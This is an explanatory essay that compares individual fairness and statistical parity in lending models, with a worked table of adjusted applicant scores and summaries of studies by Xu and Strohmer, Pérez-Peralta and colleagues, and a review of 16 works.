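Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026), in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability*, describe individual fairness and statistical parity as kinds of stability. A rule is individually fair if its output changes little when we move a person a short distance. It satisfies statistical parity if the overall approval rate stays the same when we change the proportions of the groups in the population. For example, if a lender approves 80% of one group and 40% of another, its overall rate falls from 80% to 40% as the second group's share of the population grows from 0% to 100%.

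But a rule can treat similar customers alike and still charge groups different average rates, or do the reverse. Under the score rule, one point of score changes a person's interest rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but the average rate rises from 10% in population A to 14% in population B. Under the rank rule, the average is 12% in both populations, but A2 and B1 pay different rates despite having the same score.

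Xu and Strohmer (2024), in *On the (In)Compatibility Between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness*, asked when a firm can have both kinds of protection without giving up more accuracy than parity requires. They look for the adjustment to a model's predictions that achieves parity with the smallest average squared change. For two groups of equal size, this means ranking people within their own group and giving the two people at each rank the average of their predictions. The last column below shows the result for the eight applicants.

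| Applicant | Original score | Halfway to parity | Full parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 90 | 87.5 | 85 |
| A2 and A3 | 80 | 72.5 | 65 |
| A4 | 50 | 47.5 | 45 |
| B1 | 80 | 82.5 | 85 |
| B2 and B3 | 50 | 57.5 | 65 |
| B4 | 40 | 42.5 | 45 |
| **Average of A** | **75** | **70** | **65** |
| **Average of B** | **55** | **60** | **65** |

The method keeps everyone's order within their group, so it can't favor the wrong members of B. But A2 and B1 both started at 80 and end up 20 points apart. If distance is the difference between the original scores, theirs is zero, so any limit on the slope, however loose, requires them to get equal results. Making only half the adjustment still leaves them 10 points apart. Xu and Strohmer proved that this conflict always occurs unless the predictions already satisfy parity. Adding the same random noise to everybody's result doesn't remove it.

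Their proof assumes that the adjustment must work for every possible score in both groups. If no member of B could have the same score as a member of A, there might be no pair at distance zero, and the two standards could coexist. The result also depends on a metric that ignores group membership. Xu and Strohmer describe the dispute as similarity within one's own group versus similarity in the whole population, which is close to Binns's diagnosis.

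They also consider a looser individual standard, under which people less than ε apart must receive results less than δ apart. Two people with the same score may then receive slightly different results. If L is the largest change that the adjustment makes to anyone's score, full parity is compatible with this standard whenever

L ≤ (δ − ε)/2.

In the table, L is 15, for A2, A3, B2 and B3. If ε is five points, the formula guarantees compatibility once δ reaches 35. That is a loose standard, though a δ just above 20 would be enough for these applicants. With a stricter δ, the firm can move everyone part of the way. At δ = 20, for instance, the formula guarantees that it can move them halfway, which cuts the gap between the groups' averages from 20 points to ten.

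Individual and group fairness can both hold in nontrivial cases, although Benítez-Peña and colleagues take this research to show that they can't. Xu and Strohmer consider only rules that lose no more accuracy than parity requires, and they require the whole distribution of predictions to match across groups. For a yes-or-no decision, parity only requires the groups to have equal average chances of approval. If the lender approves each member of groups C and D with a probability equal to their score, both groups have an approval rate of 60%, everybody with the same score has the same chance, and the lender still makes full use of the scores.

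This works only if the averages match, and those of groups A and B do not. Suppose the lender treats people with the same score alike, using a single rule p that sets the chance of approval for each score. Equal approval rates for A and B then require p(90) + p(80) = p(50) + p(40). If the lender never gives a higher score a lower chance, all four chances must be equal, which means ignoring the scores.

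### Experiments that impose both

Most methods for combining the two standards look for a compromise during training. The model minimizes

prediction error + λ₁ × (gap between groups) + λ₂ × (inconsistency between similar people),

and whoever trains it chooses the two weights. A larger λ₁ favors parity, and a larger λ₂ favors individual fairness.

Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2026), in *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness*, link people in a network and let linked people's predictions influence one another until the predictions stop changing. To promote individual fairness, they link each person to their nearest neighbors. To promote parity, they link the members of each group to a point that represents the group, then link those points to one another. They also combine both kinds of link in one network, whose predictions in theory approach a solution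 that satisfies both sets of constraints.

They tested the method on 100 simulated data sets of 5,000 people each, in which a biased feature influenced the outcome, and compared it with an ordinary logistic regression. They measured group fairness by the gap between the groups' shares of favorable predictions, and individual fairness by the average difference between a person's prediction and the mean prediction for that person's five nearest neighbors.

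Individual fairness improved, with inconsistency between neighbors falling by at most 33% from an already low level. Median accuracy fell by 3% to 13%, depending on the network. Group fairness didn't improve. The network designed for parity scored worst on it, and the mixed networks also seemed to widen the gap between groups.

One possible reason is that the theory equalizes the groups' average scores, while the test counts how many people score above a cut-off. Four people with scores of 40, 40, 40 and 80 have the same average as four with 55, 55, 55 and 35, but with a cut-off of 50, one person passes in the first group and three pass in the second. The individual result also has a limit. For simplicity, the researchers used ordinary straight-line distance between records, so the result shows more consistency between people with similar data, who may not deserve similar treatment.

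Benítez-Peña and colleagues reviewed 16 works that address both individual and group fairness. They conclude that neither standard is enough on its own and that the field is still immature. Researchers keep testing their methods on the same few data sets, with the Adult income data and the German Credit data each appearing in nine of the 16 works. Only 56% of the works come with public code, and only one systematically compares fairness, accuracy and the amount of computation required.

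According to the review, there is also little guidance on how to choose weights such as λ₁ and λ₂, or how to align them with the law. A lender can use these methods to see what it would give up under each compromise, but it still has to decide how much inconsistency between similar applicants to accept in exchange for a smaller gap.
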